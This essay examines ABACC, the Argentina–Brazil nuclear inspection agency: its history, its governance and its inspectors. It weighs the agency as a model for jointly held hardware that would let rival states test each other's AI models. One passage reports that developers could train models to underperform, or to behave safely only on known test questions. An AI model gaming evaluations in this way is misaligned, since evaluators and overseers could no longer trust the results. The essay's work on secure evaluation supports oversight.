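# ABACC, the Argentina–Brazil Nuclear Inspection Agency, as a Model for Joint Custody of AI Evaluation Hardware

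## What is ABACC, and why would rival states want something like it for AI?

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is an intergovernmental agency, based in Rio de Janeiro, through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. The two countries founded it in July 1991, after a decade of slowly opening their nuclear programmes to each other. Inspectors from each country work in the other, checking that nobody has taken uranium or plutonium out of civilian use to make a bomb.

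ABACC is a small agency. For 2025 it reports 75 facilities under safeguards, 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras. Most of the facilities are laboratories, storage sites and research reactors. At the end of 2024 the list also included eight power reactors, two still under construction, and five uranium enrichment plants, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Argentina and Brazil wrote in a United Nations document, *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency* (2025), that their reciprocal inspections have "no parallel in the world". They had reason to praise the agency because they were asking the General Assembly to grant it observer status, but *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) also calls it the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency.

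Governments that distrust each other may want to test each other's most capable AI models. Such a model would be secret, valuable and inside the rival's borders, much like an enrichment plant. An agency with staff from both sides, like ABACC, could conceivably look after the computers that run the tests. How far ABACC is a precedent for that depends on what its staff do in a nuclear plant.

### What nuclear inspectors look for

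Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic weight) that most reactors and all ordinary uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is based in Vienna and inspects nuclear facilities around the world, classifies uranium as low enriched if that share is below 20 percent and high enriched if it is 20 percent or more. A bomb-maker could use high enriched uranium without enriching it further. The other bomb material is plutonium, which barely exists in nature but forms in uranium fuel while the fuel is in a reactor.

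Either route can start in a civilian plant. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations already has much of the equipment needed to enrich it further, and a country with reactors has plutonium in its spent fuel. Inspectors therefore learn little from the buildings alone and have to track the material.

Inspectors are trying to catch diversion. For states that have put all their nuclear material under inspection, the IAEA defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors therefore don't need to find a weapon or a plan for one, because removing material from peaceful use for a purpose nobody can explain also counts as diversion.

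Safeguards check for diversion through audits of the plant's books, measurements, laboratory samples, cameras and seals. ABACC applies a single set of rules, the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), which ABACC's *Our Work* describes as covering all nuclear materials in all nuclear activities in both countries. The IAEA acknowledges that safeguards cannot provide absolute assurance, so it aims for credible assurance and a risk of early detection high enough to deter a government from attempting diversion. A version of this system for AI should probably start with the same modest standard.

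Inspectors measure nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below 20 percent enrichment. The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so the total weight depends on the enrichment. At 90 percent, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium. At 4 percent, a common level for reactor fuel, 75 kilograms is contained in nearly 1.9 tonnes. For natural uranium, the IAEA uses ten tonnes. The significant quantity is a planning figure that includes an allowance for material lost in making a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects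 the mistake, which people often make, of describing it as the minimum needed for a bomb.

The 4,780 significant quantities that ABACC reports for 2025 are therefore not 4,780 bombs' worth of ready material. The unit measures natural uranium and reactor fuel on the same scale as plutonium, although these materials take very different amounts of time to turn into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning low enriched uranium into the metal parts of a bomb would take 3 to 12 months, compared with 7 to 10 days for plutonium or high enriched uranium already in metal form.

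The IAEA does this work for most of the world, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports, but its reach varies. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, IAEA inspectors choose from a list of facilities that the state draws up. In Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC inspect together and share many of their instruments.

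### Testing a model that its owner will not hand over

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the owner knowing. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), developers guard the weights closely because they represent a huge investment, contain trade secrets, and give the model capabilities that could do harm in other hands. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside tester an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to keep the tester's questions private.

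Suppose state A wants to test a model that belongs to state B. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the United States and China as an example. They suggest that A might want to confirm that B's capabilities are advancing slowly, or that one side might want to show that its model has a particular property. They see several difficulties. A has to be sure that it is testing the model B really uses, not a tamer substitute. The testing must not reveal either side's secrets. The tests also have to measure what they are supposed to measure, which Scher and Thiergart regard as a long, separate scientific project that secure hardware would not advance.

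The secrecy is awkward because B will not give A the weights and A will not show B the questions. A's main reason, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is that a developer who knows the questions can train the model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain information about biological weapons. Questions also leak without any bad faith. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others (2024), who found strong evidence that roughly half of the 31 models they examined had been trained on leaked test data.

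So A cannot test B's model in the ordinary way, by sending it questions over the internet and reading the answers. B's servers would receive every question in plain text, and A would have to trust B about which model had answered.

Engineers have a partial solution in the secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts whatever it holds in memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares the fingerprint with the program it has approved. Only after both have checked it do they send in their data over encrypted connections, with B supplying the weights and A the questions. The enclave runs the test and releases the result, and the operators shut it down. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-software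 group OpenMined. They used public stand-ins for the weights and questions, namely GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, and an open set of biology questions. The test itself took under two hours.

Trask and colleagues then did this with real secrets. They tested Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark that belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. In a further test with Singapore's AI safety institute, they used a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. They cite an estimate that the encryption reduces speed by less than 5 percent. The delays came from legal agreements, code review and coordination between organisations. This is a small argument for a standing agency, which could settle such matters once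 and reuse the arrangements.

This is real progress for a company and an outside tester, but it leaves the largest gap open when the two parties are rival states. Trask and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the firm that runs the computers and the firm that made the chip do not collude against the user. In their pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave. Some of Google's model code also stayed closed to the testers, who came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They knew this and accepted the setup. It is hard to imagine a government accepting it from a rival, because it would be relying on a company that the rival government can give orders to.

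Physical possession of the machine makes matters worse, because someone with access to it and a state's resources may be able to defeat a chip's built-in protections. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its version of the technology to withstand advanced physical threats. But the machine has to be on somebody's territory. A would worry about B's engineers reading the questions or faking the answers if the machine were in B, and B would worry about its weights if the machine were in A.Putting it in a neutral country would only give a third government access. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of a "mutually trusted data center", where both sides think a leak very unlikely, but somebody would have to make it trustworthy and keep it that way.

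### Inspecting a machine, holding it and running it

ABACC does a narrower job than this for nuclear plants, so adapting it to AI would take more than replacing centrifuges with computers. Separating three easily confused roles shows why.

Inspecting a facility means checking something that another party runs, as an auditor does when counting the cash in a bank's vault. Custody means physical control, the power to decide who can reach, open, move or alter a thing. Whoever holds the keys to the vault has custody of it. Operating the vault means using it for its purpose, as the bank's clerks do when they move money in and out. The auditor can do good work without the keys, and a bank that is happy to let an auditor in may be unwilling to let the auditor keep them.

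ABACC inspects nuclear plants throughout Argentina and Brazil, but the plants stay under national control. According to ABACC, inspectors come to the agency before a visit for a briefing and to collect their instruments and metal seals. The plant's operator accompanies them for the whole visit. Afterwards they write a report and return the instruments, along with any seals they removed or did not use. ABACC does not run any reactors or centrifuges, and it does not own the uranium it counts. The preamble to the Quadripartite Agreement, which Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991, recalls the two countries' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Dunlap reports that ABACC cannot afford its own laboratories, so existing laboratories in the two countries analyse the samples.

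With 119 inspections spread over 75 facilities, ABACC inspects the average facility less than twice a year, though it visits some plants far more often. It relies on cameras and seals when no inspector is present, which is most of the year. According to ABACC, its inspectors applied 1,265 seals during 2024, and the agency owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' plants. Because this equipment stays in buildings that belong to someone else, it is useful only if the operators cannot open, move or alter it without ABACC finding out.

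A computer for testing a rival's model would be in much the same position as one of those cameras. It would stand on a host state's territory, surrounded by the host's own people, and both sides would have to believe that the host had not tampered with it. The relevant evidence that rivals could trust such a machine is therefore ABACC's record with cameras and seals, rather than its 119 inspections, which show that Argentina and Brazil let each other in to look. But the computer would be a far more valuable target than a camera, and somebody would have to operate it, loading B's weights and A's questions and releasing the result. ABACC has never done that kind of work for any plant.

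## How did Argentina and Brazil come to open their nuclear plants to each other?

Until the 1990s neither Argentina nor Brazil let outsiders inspect its whole nuclear programme. Both let IAEA inspectors check plants and fuel bought abroad, but each was also building its own plants, some of them secret, which no foreigner could enter. Both stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and bars every other member from having any. Officials in both capitals thought the treaty would leave their countries permanently behind in nuclear technology.

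Brazil first proposed nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1967, and the two countries founded ABACC 24 years later. They made almost no progress in the first half of that period, partly because of a dispute over a river.

### The dams came first

Brazil and Paraguay were planning a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu, on the Paraná River, 17 kilometres upstream from the Argentine border. Argentina planned its own dam on the river at Corpus and wanted a say in what its neighbours did with the water. The dispute reached the United Nations, and the Argentine and Brazilian armed forces kept plans for war with each other.

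Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, count four attempts to draft a nuclear agreement between 1967 and 1979, three by Brazil and one by Argentina. All four failed, for various reasons. The dam became an explicit obstacle in 1974, when President Ernesto Geisel of Brazil decided that nuclear talks would have to wait for a settlement. When Brazilian diplomats raised nuclear cooperation again in August 1979, this time the Argentines replied that the dam had to come first.

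Argentina and Brazil settled the dispute in October 1979, when Argentina accepted Itaipu and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty on the use of the river. In January 1980 Carlos Castro Madero, the head of Argentina's nuclear commission, gave the Brazilians a proposal. On 17 May Presidents Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, both generals, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in Buenos Aires, during the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935.

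Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge write in *Argentina and Brazil* that the agreement covered research, uranium prospecting, training, safety and the protection of nuclear material. Under a related deal, a Brazilian state company built parts of the pressure vessel for an Argentine reactor. The two governments also agreed to coordinate their positions in international meetings. But neither renounced nuclear weapons, as Dunlap points out, and neither gained any right to look inside the other's plants.

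Two years later Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Brazil condemned the invasion but supported Argentina's claim to the islands, and after Argentina's defeat the Brazilian embassy in London represented Argentine interests there. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge think the war produced a kind of unwritten alliance between the two countries. The war also brought down Argentina's military government.

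### The proposal that Brazil kept refusing

The earliest known plan for mutual inspection came from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois. In August 1977 he travelled to Buenos Aires and Brasília and suggested that the two countries inspect each other outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which might calm suspicions in Washington. The Brazilian foreign ministry immediately dismissed the idea. The Argentines liked it, and Mallea and colleagues found that Argentina repeatedly tried to persuade Brazil to accept it in later years.

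Meanwhile both military governments were starting secret enrichment work. Argentina revealed its plant, at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, in November 1983. It told Brazil first, in a personal letter to Figueiredo, who wrote back with congratulations. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, then a diplomat on Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that the news was a surprise. A colleague at the embassy in Buenos Aires reassured Brazilian officials by working out that Pilcaniyeu did not have enough electricity to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

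Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president a few weeks later. He wanted good relations with Brazil, both to restore his country's standing and to strengthen his hand against his own armed forces. In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, unofficially suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. This would have been a real concession, because both governments had long claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals, and a device that can do that is almost the same as a bomb. Argentina agreed, but Abdenur's ministry found no support for the idea elsewhere in the Brazilian government and had to withdraw it.

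Early in 1985 Alfonsín proposed a system of bilateral safeguards. By then Brazil was also returning to civilian rule, but under a weaker president, José Sarney, who had close ties to the military. He took over because the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, had died before taking office. That September a Brazilian general, Leônidas Gonçalves, publicly advocated building nuclear weapons. In October Argentine officials reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

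Argentina and Brazil were still far apart on nuclear inspections in November 1985, when their presidents, Alfonsín and Sarney, were due to meet. *Information for the Meeting on Nuclear Issues with Argentine Authorities* (1985), a Brazilian foreign ministry briefing paper dated 8 November, advised rejecting mutual inspections if the Argentines proposed them. Four days later Argentine diplomats brought a draft statement to Brasília, according to a report to Sarney in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, a collection of declassified documents. An unsigned text in the same archive, probably that draft, commits the presidents to "a system of mutual guarantees" covering nuclear materials, equipment and facilities (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1985). The declaration they signed at Foz do Iguaçu on 30 November contained a promise of peaceful use and set up a joint working group, which the Brazilians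 had offered in place of safeguards.

Alfonsín also asked Sarney, there and then, to visit the Itaipu dam with him. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, later said the gesture was meant to show that the old quarrel was over.

### What the visits could show

The new relationship was tested in August 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled two deep shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon region. Brazil sent the Argentines an unofficial note saying that the shafts were for nuclear waste. The Argentines had reason to doubt this but did not press the point. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, calls their general approach "strategic patience". The Argentines knew that Sarney had less freedom than Alfonsín, and expected Brazil to move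 slowly.

Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu, which he knew had worried Brazil. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes the invitation as an attempt to make both programmes more transparent. Sarney went in July 1987. He told the journalist Isabel Fleck, in *Argentina estava dez anos a frente na questao nuclear diz ex presidente*, that the visit showed Argentina to be ten years ahead of Brazil. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of their joint statement at Viedma, the presidents said they meant to end the secrecy around their programmes.

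Less than two months later, Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium as well. Sarney first sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín in person, just as Argentina had given Brazil advance notice in 1983. Alfonsín's reply of 4 September begins "My dear President and friend" (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1987). Ricupero thought the announcement made cooperation easier because Brazil's nuclear establishment, which had hated negotiating while Argentina was ahead, now felt it had "tied the game".

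A ten-year lead in July is hard to reconcile with a tie in September. The two men may have meant different things, since Brazilian officials generally thought Argentina was stronger in research and weaker in industry. The discrepancy also shows how little a presidential tour can establish, because the host chooses the place and the day, and the guest doesn't check the plant's records or measure its uranium.

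Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney not to return Alfonsín's invitation. He feared, correctly, that each step towards openness would create pressure for another, but Sarney could hardly refuse. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Aramar, the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in São Paulo state, and in November Sarney saw Argentina's plant at Ezeiza for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. According to Spektor, the visits and the accompanying statements also helped both presidents to assert civilian control over programmes that the military had run.

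### Agreeing on the books before founding an agency

Meanwhile, engineers from both countries were doing less visible work in a technical working group that began in the mid-1980s. Two ABACC directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, described the group to Dunlap in 2014. Until it began, each country had tracked its nuclear material in its own way. The group met every month, alternating between Argentina and Brazil, and developed a single system of accounting and control, "a sort of mini-IAEA".

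An inspector cannot check a neighbour's inventory if the two countries sort their material differently or disagree about which plants matter most. By 1990, Argentina and Brazil had therefore developed common criteria for classifying materials and facilities and for judging their importance, along with a plan for reciprocal inspections of every facility. Peixoto told Dunlap that the political decision to create an agency became possible only after this technical work.

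The evidence that the meetings were monthly is what the directors said almost thirty years later. The diplomats met less often. At Iperó in 1988 the presidents turned the 1985 working group into a permanent committee that was supposed to meet every four months, so the monthly meetings were presumably those of the specialists under it. But a document from the time supports the order of events that Peixoto described. Burns (1990), in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, sent members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission the text that Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil had signed at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990. In it the presidents approved an accounting system that the permanent committee had already agreed on, but did not mention a new agency.

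Menem and Collor gave their officials 45 days to exchange lists of all nuclear facilities, declare their initial stocks of nuclear material, and carry out the first reciprocal inspections. These inspections came after 23 years of proposals and covered the records in each country's central register.

In *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia* (2014), Oliveira and Marcusso Do Canto, who both worked for ABACC, describe the approval of the common system as the definitive step before the agency's creation. On 18 July 1991, the two governments signed the Bilateral Agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, which created ABACC to run the system and banned all nuclear explosions, including "peaceful" ones. On 13 December, just over a year after approving the common system, they signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which brought in the IAEA.

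The steps that needed the least trust therefore came first. A country can settle a dispute about a dam, sell its neighbour reactor parts or send advance notice of an announcement without relying much on the neighbour's honesty. The visits were riskier, and by 1990 Menem and Collor were citing them as evidence of "mutual confidence". Each country let the other's inspectors in only after that. In their edited volume, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler broadly accept the political scientist Jacques Hymans's view that the nuclear arrangements were more a symptom of trust than its cause. They add that inspections still had a purpose between governments that trusted each other, because later leaders might be different.

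For AI, the working group may be the easiest part to imitate. Engineers from rival countries could agree on how to describe and record a model test long before their governments agreed on who should guard the hardware.

### Was there an arms race to stop?

Historians disagree about how much danger all this removed, and Spektor sorts them into two schools. The first, which he associates with João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, holds that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other, until Argentina became too weak to compete. The second holds that the two countries mistrusted each other but did not seriously fear each other's nuclear plans, and worried more about the nuclear powers' attempts to restrict them.

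Spektor and Wheeler tried to find out in March 2012 by questioning former negotiators from both countries for three days in Rio de Janeiro, using declassified documents to prompt their memories. The results favoured the second school. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes "a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear rivalry". Few Brazilians had wanted a bomb, and those who did were isolated. The navy, which won the struggle for control of Brazil's programme, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against weapons. Argentine officials knew that Brazil was secretly trying to enrich uranium, and mostly sympathised. The CIA also reported in October 1983 that it had no evidence of a Brazilian weapons programme.

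Still, Argentina and Brazil do seem to have been nuclear rivals of some sort, even if nobody in Brasília expected an Argentine attack. Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its efforts on enrichment after the Argentine announcement of 1983. In November 1984, a secret paper from Brazil's National Security Council listed producing nuclear explosives among the aims of the country's secret programme. When *Folha de São Paulo* published details of the paper in 1995, the general who had signed it said the explosives were for engineering works. The shafts at Cachimbo, one of which Collor closed in a public ceremony in September 1990, are also hard to explain away.

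The negotiators' memories are not the best evidence on this point either. Mallea and colleagues warn that former officials tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than the documents show, because the success story helps both countries resist more intrusive inspections. At a meeting in Israel in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that the Cachimbo shafts had caused serious concern, but in Rio in 2012, Roberto Ornstein of Argentina's nuclear commission remembered "some bewilderment".

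Argentina and Brazil probably raced each other for enrichment technology, and some Brazilians wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. There is no good evidence that either government was close to building one or expected the other to build one. This weakens ABACC as a precedent for rivals who fear each other's programmes.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

Scholars have credited the outcome to democracy, trust among engineers, resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, American pressure and economic integration. The order of events makes some of these explanations more convincing than others.

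| Date | Step | President of Argentina | President of Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Settlement of the dam dispute | Videla (military) | Figueiredo (military) |
| May 1980 | Nuclear cooperation agreement | Videla (military) | Figueiredo (military) |
| November 1985 | Foz do Iguaçu declaration and working group | Alfonsín (elected) | Sarney (civilian, without a popular vote) |
| July 1987 | Visit to Pilcaniyeu | Alfonsín | Sarney |
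| April 1988 | Visit to Aramar | Alfonsín | Sarney |
| November 1990 | Approval of the common accounting system | Menem (elected) | Collor (elected) |
| July 1991 | Bilateral Agreement creating ABACC | Menem | Collor |
| December 1991 | Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA | Menem | Collor |

Generals on both sides settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so democracy cannot explain how the cooperation began. It better explains what followed, since every presidential visit to a secret plant and every inspection came after the return to civilian rule. But Sarney's civilian government turned down mutual inspections in 1985, so civilian rule alone was not enough. The participants in Rio doubted that Tancredo Neves, who was more suspicious of Argentina and less interested in foreign affairs, would have gone as far or as fast as Sarney did.

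Fernández Moreno believes that trust grew first among engineers and technicians and then spread to politicians. Some evidence supports this. Castro Madero and his Brazilian counterpart, Hervásio de Carvalho, knew each other from the IAEA's board long before they worked on the 1980 agreement, and the two nuclear commissions began regular technical exchanges in 1977. But Argentina's nuclear commission had already agreed to cooperate in December 1967, and the Argentine foreign ministry blocked the plan. Good relations between engineers could not overcome the dispute about the dams. The specialists also didn't always favour openness, as Nazareth's advice to Sarney shows.

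Argentina and Brazil both resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both abstained when the United Nations General Assembly voted on it in June 1968. But they shared this grievance for 12 years before they signed a nuclear agreement with each other, so something must have made it more urgent, and that was probably American policy. In 1978 the US Congress passed a law cutting off nuclear exports to countries that would not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The United States also persuaded West Germany to withhold sensitive technology from Brazil, and stopped supplying fuel for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru.

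This pressure at first backfired, and both countries pushed ahead with enrichment in secret. But it also gave them a reason to work together. In Spektor's account, Brazil came to see a common front with Argentina as protection against outside controls. Mutual inspection offered a way to reassure the world without joining a treaty that both countries considered unfair. The Americans also supported the idea of bilateral inspections and sometimes paid for joint training. Grievance and pressure together fit the timing of 1980 better than any other explanation, and they account for the unusual arrangement that resulted. Both countries later joined the treaty anyway, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

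Economic integration came too late to have started the process. Trade between the two countries was modest in the 1970s. They signed their first big integration accords in 1986 and founded the Mercosur trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay in March 1991, four months before ABACC. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge think the influence ran mostly the other way, because the nuclear agreements removed an obstacle to Mercosur.

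Economic trouble better explains the final rush to an agreement. Nuclear budgets shrank throughout the 1980s, and finance ministries in both countries complained that the programmes scared off foreign investors. Menem and Collor both won office in 1989 by promising to beat inflation, and both wanted better relations with the West as the Cold War ended. Ornstein, who took part in the negotiations, thought that Menem's foreign ministers rushed them to please Washington. He recalled that during the talks with the IAEA in Rio, an exasperated Brazilian delegate drew its negotiator, Mohamed ElBaradei, as a camel, with the head of the Argentine delegation on his back urging him to go faster.

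## Who governs, staffs and pays for ABACC?

Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing Commission, supply six of the twelve officials in its Secretariat, and pay half its budget. These rules come from the Bilateral Agreement, a short treaty whose full text appears in the Brazilian foreign ministry's journal *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (Ministério das Relações Exteriores, 1991). The equal split helped make the agency acceptable to both governments, but it gives nobody the authority to settle disagreements between them.

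### The Commission

The Commission sets ABACC's direction and supervises its work. According to ABACC, each government currently sends one foreign ministry diplomat and one nuclear official. Argentina's nuclear official comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Authority, and Brazil's comes from the National Nuclear Energy Commission.

Under the treaty, the Commission's four members give the Secretariat instructions and appoint its professional staff. They also approve the budget, the inspection procedures and the list of inspectors. If something looks wrong in one country's nuclear material accounts, the Commission notifies that country, which must correct it. If one country breaks the agreement, the Commission informs both governments.

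The Commission doesn't run the agency from day to day. In 2011 it held three ordinary meetings, in April, August and December, and two extraordinary ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington.

ABACC's Commission is made up of serving officials, which is hard to reconcile with Dunlap's description of the agency as independent of the political leadership in both countries. The two ABACC directors he interviewed seem more accurate in contrasting their agency with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency, which doesn't answer to national nuclear authorities. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* makes a narrower claim, that the agency is independent "in implementing its verification activities". The treaty supports that claim better, because no government official gives orders to an inspector during a mission.

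Officials also move between the Commission and the Secretariat it supervises. Agustín Arbor González represented Argentina's nuclear regulator on the Commission when Dunlap wrote in 2022, and he later signed ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) as Secretary, the head of the Secretariat.

### The Secretariat

ABACC's permanent staff consists of only twelve Secretariat officials and eleven administrative and support staff. The most senior Argentine and Brazilian officials alternate each year as Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The treaty required the first Secretary to come from the country that did not host the headquarters, which was Argentina. Arbor González, an Argentine, signed the report for 2023, and Marco Marzo, a Brazilian, signed the one for 2024.

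Below them, one Argentine and one Brazilian share each of the four technical sectors:

- Operations plans the inspections and carries them out.
- Accounting processes the records that the two countries send in, along with the data that inspectors collect.
- Technical support maintains and calibrates the instruments, and keeps track of the samples that go to laboratories.
- Planning and evaluation writes the annual inspection plan and judges the results.

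The last two posts, for finance and institutional relations, have one officer each.

This arrangement lets an official from each country follow the evidence at every stage in the office. A Brazilian who wanted to hide a finding about a Brazilian plant would have to get it past the Argentine who does the same job. The yearly change of Secretary matters less than it might seem, because the Secretary has little discretion over whether to report problems. The treaty requires the Secretariat to inform the Commission immediately of any discrepancy it finds in either country's records.

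### Inspectors on loan

ABACC borrows all its inspectors from the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear industries, one mission at a time, and they keep their regular jobs.

The directors told Dunlap that the national nuclear commission recommends engineers to serve as inspectors. The government then proposes them to ABACC, and ABACC's Commission lists those it finds qualified. For each inspection, the Secretariat chooses people from the list and instructs them. During the mission they are officers of the Secretariat and answer only to it. Afterward they write their report and return to their regular jobs.

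Under the treaty, the Secretariat must send Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. ABACC's figures for 2024 show that the work was divided unevenly. An inspector-day in the table is one inspector working for one day, and the averages assume that the borrowed inspectors did all of the work.

| 2024 | Argentine inspectors | Brazilian inspectors |
|---|---|---|
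| On the list | 47 | 53 |
| Called up | 28 | 27 |
| Country they inspect | Brazil | Argentina |
| Facilities there at the end of the year | 25 | 50 |
| Inspector-days there | 387 | 156 |
| Average days per inspector called up | about 14 | about 6 |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took up about two and a half times as many inspector-days. This was partly because ABACC had to keep inspectors at the Angra 2 nuclear power plant almost continuously from April to September, while its operators moved spent fuel into dry storage. Because Argentine inspectors cover Brazil's facilities, Argentina lent far more of its engineers' time than Brazil did, though ABACC called up nearly the same number of people from each country.

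### Do insiders make good inspectors?

ABACC thinks that people who work in the nuclear industry are more effective at inspecting it. Fernández Moreno, one of the agency's two directors, told Dunlap that its teams know the technical details of any plant they visit, whereas IAEA inspectors may be looking at technology they don't know well. This is plausible, because someone who has worked on a fuel production line has a good idea of how much uranium normally gets stuck in the equipment, and so of when an operator's excuse for missing material is poor.

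But ABACC's inspectors get much less practice than the IAEA's. According to Marzo (2025), the IAEA had around 300 inspectors in 2023, who spent over 14,000 days on verification in the field, or about 47 days each. The 55 people ABACC called on in 2024 averaged about 10. The two agencies may count days differently, but the gap is wide, and it helps explain why ABACC puts so much effort into training. Its courses and workshops trained 81 inspectors in 2023 and 51 in 2024. In October 2026 ABACC held a five-day course for new Argentine inspectors in Buenos Aires, at the headquarters of Argentina's nuclear regulator.

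The more serious worry is that inspectors depend on employers at home. They make their careers in their own country's nuclear industry and need their government's support to get on the list. They inspect only the other country, which removes the most obvious danger, because no inspector has to report on his own employer. An Argentine engineer also has no obvious reason to cover up for a Brazilian plant.

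An Argentine inspector might still go easy on a Brazilian plant. Brazilian engineers will soon be inspecting Argentine plants, perhaps including his own, and they could be strict in return if he is strict with them. Both governments would also prefer that ABACC find nothing wrong. The cross-national rule doesn't protect against leniency that suits both sides, so the outside world has to rely on the IAEA, whose inspectors reach their own conclusions.

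Inspections also put commercial secrets at risk, because an engineer who knows enough to spot a hidden pipe also knows enough to learn from the neighbour's centrifuges. The treaty forbids inspectors to reveal confidential information about the plants, even after they have left ABACC. But each country punishes only its own nationals, under its own law, wherever the offence took place. If an Argentine inspector passed Brazilian secrets to his employer, Brazil would depend on Argentina to prosecute him for a leak that helped Argentine industry.

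Borrowing engineers from the nuclear industry to serve as inspectors still seems reasonable for Argentina and Brazil. Their nuclear industries had been working together for a decade when ABACC began, and both governments could more easily afford to lend engineers for a week or two than to pay for a large professional inspectorate. AI developers would have more to steal from each other, so they might well prefer inspectors who don't go back to a competitor afterwards.

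### Paying for it

ABACC costs about $5 million a year, which Argentina and Brazil split equally. That figure, from Dunlap in 2022, appears to be the most recent public one. The treaty requires only that the two countries provide the money "de forma equitativa" (equitably), which need not mean half each.

Marzo puts the IAEA's regular safeguards budget at around €150 million. ABACC therefore runs on about 3 percent of that, though it covers only two countries. It saves money by borrowing laboratories as well as inspectors.

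Each government contributes roughly $2.5 million, so neither has much reason to complain about the price. Because their shares are equal, neither can demand a larger say on the grounds that it pays more. But with only two contributors, ABACC would lose half its income at once if one stopped paying, and the treaty contains no specific penalty for late payment.

### What the treaty lets ABACC do

Argentina and Brazil gave ABACC legal personality, so the law treats it as a body separate from both countries. It can hire contractors, go to court and, with the express permission of both governments, make international agreements.

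ABACC used this last power the day after the Bilateral Agreement came into force, when it signed the Quadripartite Agreement. ABACC says it has since signed cooperation agreements of its own, including with the United States Department of Energy in 1994, Euratom in 1999 and South Korea's nuclear control institute in 2006.

ABACC also has an agreement with Brazil, its host country, on the agency's obligations, privileges and immunities, which Brazil's *Decreto 1090* (1994) put into effect. The agreement gives ABACC its own legal status in Rio de Janeiro, independent of the Brazilian nuclear commission. A separate protocol between Argentina and Brazil covers inspectors and other staff travelling on ABACC business.

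Legal personality is useful for custody because it lets the agency own things, such as its cameras, that then belong to neither government. The agency could presumably own a computer in the same way.

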